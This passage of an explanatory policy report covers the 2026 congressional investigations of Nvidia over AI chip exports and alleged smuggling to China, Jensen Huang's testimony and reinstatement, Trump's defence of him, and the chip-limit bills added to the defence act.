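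From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies even if no bill passes, because investigations do not need the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts predicted so many subpoenas that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper.

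## November and December 2026: Nvidia before Congress

Republicans still chaired the congressional committees in the last weeks of 2026 and used them to investigate Nvidia while Trump was defending its chief executive, Jensen Huang. They first investigated smuggled chips, then sales that Trump's own officials had approved. At the main public hearing on 3 December, Republican senators broke with Trump to a degree that the Associated Press called startling in a report carried by WHDH.

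### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. American authorities are investigating whether it smuggled restricted chips to China, which it denies, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, after Nvidia employees visited a Megaspeed data centre and got the impression that the company did not want them to inspect some of the equipment. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

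More evidence of smuggling emerged in December 2025, when the Justice Department announced a crackdown on an operation that had smuggled H200 chips to China. Trump said the same day that he would allow licensed sales of the chip, as Alper reported in *Senator calls for Nvidia CEO to testify*.

The inquiry became a national scandal in November 2026, when Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. American officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang testified that he had not believed she was an intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). The affair matters to the inquiry partly because it was under way when Nvidia stopped selling to her company. Huang said it lasted from late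 2024 to early 2026, according to *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (The Korea Times, 2026).

Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump pressed for his return and Vice President J. D. Vance phoned the board to urge it. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that Chuck Schumer cited the reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act on chip exports.

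Senate Republicans had been much gentler with Huang a year earlier. In December 2025 he met privately with only the Republicans on the Banking Committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Mike Rounds called it "a very healthy discussion", though John Kennedy remained sceptical about selling advanced chips to China. In June 2026 Huang declined to testify at the committee's public hearing on AI and then had a private dinner with Senate Republicans. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren statement on Nvidia CEO's private dinner with Republican senators* that he could not find "even an hour" for public questions.

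### The licence records

House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast published the government's records of chip licences for China on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The 2018 export control law lets the committee release such records when keeping them secret would be against the national interest. The records show that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and 11 May 2026. The Commerce Department approved about 879,000 of them, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

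Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) gives the dates when they joined it:

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

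Together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former official who also doubted that Beijing's earlier refusals of American chips were sincere, called that share "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But three of the four were listed only after the period the records cover. When the department made its decisions, listed companies accounted for 17% of the chips, all of them for Tencent. Even that share is hard to explain, because the Pentagon had listed Tencent almost a year before anyone applied.

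McGuire also questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. The January rule limited sales to China to a share of each chip's American sales, which Khawam had estimated would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. The department had approved about that many by May, which gives McGuire some support, because officials would have reached a similar total if they had simply approved sales up to the limit. This is not proof, since the estimate was rough and the match could be a coincidence.

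Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Mast said that two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, were fakes used for smuggling. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reported that New York Times journalists had found empty offices at both addresses. RedState, citing research by the Times and the intelligence firm Strider, reported that Nvidia had also applied to sell 40,800 H200s to a company whose parent was partly owned by Alice Huang's sister. These are allegations by a committee chairman and journalists, and no court has tested them.

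Most of the approved chips had not reached China by the end of October, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s there. The White House had also argued, reasonably, when Trump first allowed the sales that smuggling to unknown buyers was very different from licensed exports to customers the government had checked. The records are evidence of what the administration chose to allow, and would be evidence of smuggling only if some of the named companies were fronts.

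Mast's position had changed considerably in a year. Shortly after the H200 decision, he expressed confidence in the White House's plan, summing it up as "Dominate", according to Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*. By January 2026 he was promoting his own bill to limit sales, but he directed his criticism at Trump's adviser David Sacks. He wrote that Sacks could recommend H200 sales to the president but that Mast's own advice was "the opposite", according to Roll Call. Publishing the licence records exposed decisions by Trump's own Commerce Department. Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the same committee, was blunter, telling Fox News that "we are arming China by selling these chips", according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

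### Whom Republicans and Democrats blamed

Leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Mast complained afterwards of "a willful blindness" and of how often Huang had said he did not know or could not recall. The next day they questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and lawmakers told reporters that he had contradicted Huang. Mast concluded that Nvidia had the kind of controls one would expect at a maker of video game chips. In November, Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's senior Democrat, had put more of the blame on the government, saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security "has failed to enforce the rules".

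The Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on 3 December showed a similar difference. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said Chinese companies got advanced chips through smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access to chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. He asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". According to the transcript from Hendrix, his opening statement did not mention the sales the administration had licensed.

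Other Republicans also focused on Nvidia. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena its directors "to find out what they were aware of", according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. After Huang said that American companies should get the best chips, Jim Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's GAIN AI Act. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill. Banks also asked him about a report that Nvidia chips had helped train AI on a satellite that Iran used to attack American bases. When Banks asked how he felt about it, Huang answered, "Terrible, sir", according to thinkbigpicture's *Jensen Huang gets bipartisan grilling*.

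Warren blamed both the company and the administration. She wanted to know how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that", and she claimed that his friends in the administration stood to make money. Mark Warner asked about the White House's part in Huang's return. Huang said Vance had been the main contact and that Trump had phoned him twice, but that he did not think Trump expected anything in return. Ruben Gallego sounded more like the Republicans. He told Huang "you sold us out" to keep Nvidia's share price high, and later told reporters that an ideology of dominating the AI industry had made Huang careless about controls.

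Blaming the company let Republicans attack a man Trump was defending without attacking Trump's decision to sell the chips. Thom Tillis went further and asked the committee to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approves the sales, if he failed to appear at a public hearing on 17 December. Senators of both parties agreed. During the hearing, according to Engadget, news reports alleged that Lutnick might have intervened to delay smuggling investigations. Lutnick wrote that he had "nothing to hide" and would attend. Scott had pointed out that Lutnick could probably wait out a subpoena until the new Congress, but Warren takes over the committee in January and would have little reason to drop the matter.

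### Huang's answers on compliance and tracing

Huang publicly conceded for the first time that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said the problem lay with companies "down the road from our customers' customers' customers". His main defence was that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them.

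That claim is carefully limited, and a company could truthfully make it after asking its customers very few questions. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked whether Huang had wondered why Nvidia's business in Singapore was growing so quickly. When Huang said it was hard to know his customers' customers, McCormick replied, "Were you even trying?"

Warren accused Huang of lying when he said in 2025 that there had been no diversion. Huang denied lying and said he still believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But he accepted that Megaspeed might have been smuggling in 2025, which CBS News described as an apparent contradiction. He said he had learned of government investigations into the company "sometime in 2024", before the interview in which he made the claim. The investigations did not prove wrongdoing, but they were a reason to speak with less certainty.

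Warren also asked whether Nvidia had understated the risk of military use in its licence applications. Huang said the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That complicates the argument that selling chips keeps Chinese developers reliant on the United States. Both claims could be true if the military avoided foreign chips while commercial developers relied on them. But one of those developers could be Tencent, which the Pentagon considers a military company.

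Huang said Nvidia's supply chain was so complex that it was difficult, if not impossible, to know exactly where every chip ended up. Warren contrasted this with an earlier claim that he knew where all of them were. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report a chip's location for government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

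The new requirement makes it harder to argue that location checks are technically infeasible, as Nvidia's industry association had suggested in March. It also supports Bill Foster's account that Nvidia had privately told him tracking was possible. But the software helps only if the chip's owner runs it without tampering, and a smuggler has good reason to disable or alter it. Huang was probably right that no company could stop smuggling by itself, though that is also a reason for the government checks his industry had resisted.

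A person familiar with the matter told NPR that the Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations but does not view the company as a target. The evidence from the hearings does not establish how many chips reached China illegally.

### Trump's defence of Huang

Trump defended Huang before, during and after the hearing. On 29 November, Trump compared Huang to the baseball player Babe Ruth and said "We want Babe Ruth on our side" (Williams, 2026, *Trump Defends Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Ahead of Hearings*). On 1 December he called Huang's testimony "very truthful", although Mast left the private session that night complaining about how little Huang could recall.

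While Huang was testifying on 3 December, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the inquiry should be "strong, tough, and concise", according to Shrivastav's *US President Trump Defends Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. If it found nothing important, he wrote, Huang should be free to get on with his work. He also warned of a financial collapse. The worry had some basis, since Nvidia's shares had lost more than a quarter of their value in a month. He insulted two senators by name, Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats. This signaled to Republicans that they should treat the inquiry as a Democratic attack, although a Republican was chairing the hearing.

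Hours later Trump gave The New York Times a softer answer. He said Republicans "should do whatever they want to do to feel comfortable" and that what came out could "very easily" change his mind, according to Freedom Bunker's *Whatever The Truth May Be* (2026). He still supported Huang and said the intelligence about Alice Huang had made little impression on him. The shift was therefore mostly in what he would tolerate from his own party, and Republicans who wanted to continue the inquiry could now quote his permission.

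### The chip limits in the defence bill

Shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott agreed to include three chip bills in the final version of the annual defence act, according to Eastland's sources. Leaders of both chambers had already approved them:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
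- **Chip Security Act.** It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act.** It would press allies to stop selling China certain chip-making equipment. If negotiations failed, the United States would impose controls on those sales itself. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies such as ASML could still do it with American permission.

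Congress had not voted on the final text by 4 December. If passed, the Blackwell ban would put into law a limit that Trump already supports, but it would not stop sales of the H200, the chip that had caused most of the argument. The White House added language on overseas data centres to AI OVERWATCH but had not endorsed the bills by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November already required licences for some chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

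A former Republican congressman argued against the three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He had voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He thinks the same could happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

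The satellite example is a real warning about driving customers away, but Huawei's growth is weaker evidence, because it continued while Washington was licensing H200s and Beijing was discouraging companies from buying them. The count does not adjust for how powerful each chip is. If foreign buyers do start avoiding American chips, the tracking requirement is more likely to be the cause than a ban on sales to China, because tracking affects customers everywhere.

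In 2025 negotiators dropped GAIN AI from the defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, but in 2026 a similar group of leaders kept three tougher measures. The scandal probably made it more embarrassing for Republican leaders to remove them, though Republican support for chip limits was much older. Mast's committee had approved AI OVERWATCH 42–2 in January, and Banks had got his version into the Senate bill by July. Democrats had also just won Congress, and Hakeem Jeffries, their likely Speaker, was promising to fight for the limits. Because the scandal came within days of the election, their effects are hard to separate.

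### Why the hearing was not about AI safety

On the day Mast published the licence records, Lori Trahan published her revised outline for the FRONTIER Act, the bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Her Republican partner had not accepted her changes. The bill remained separate from the chip bills and was not part of the defence act.

Scott's reasons for wanting chip limits would not lead him to support such a law. He told the hearing that there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence" and that America must not lose, which is the usual argument against domestic safety rules. Most of the direct cost of chip limits also comes from lost sales to a rival, whereas most of the direct cost of safety rules falls on American developers.

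Huang's testimony gives supporters of safety rules an argument against self-regulation. He told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. If one of the world's most valuable companies could misjudge its importance, a laboratory might misjudge the danger of its model. Mike Johnson had said in September that the laboratories could police themselves, and Scott's question about perpetual oversight would be a reasonable reply. But Scott was asking about technology that China wanted to obtain, not about systems that their makers might fail to control.

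A large vote for the defence act would not show how many Republicans accept that argument, or even how many support the chip limits, because the act also includes a pay rise for the armed forces.
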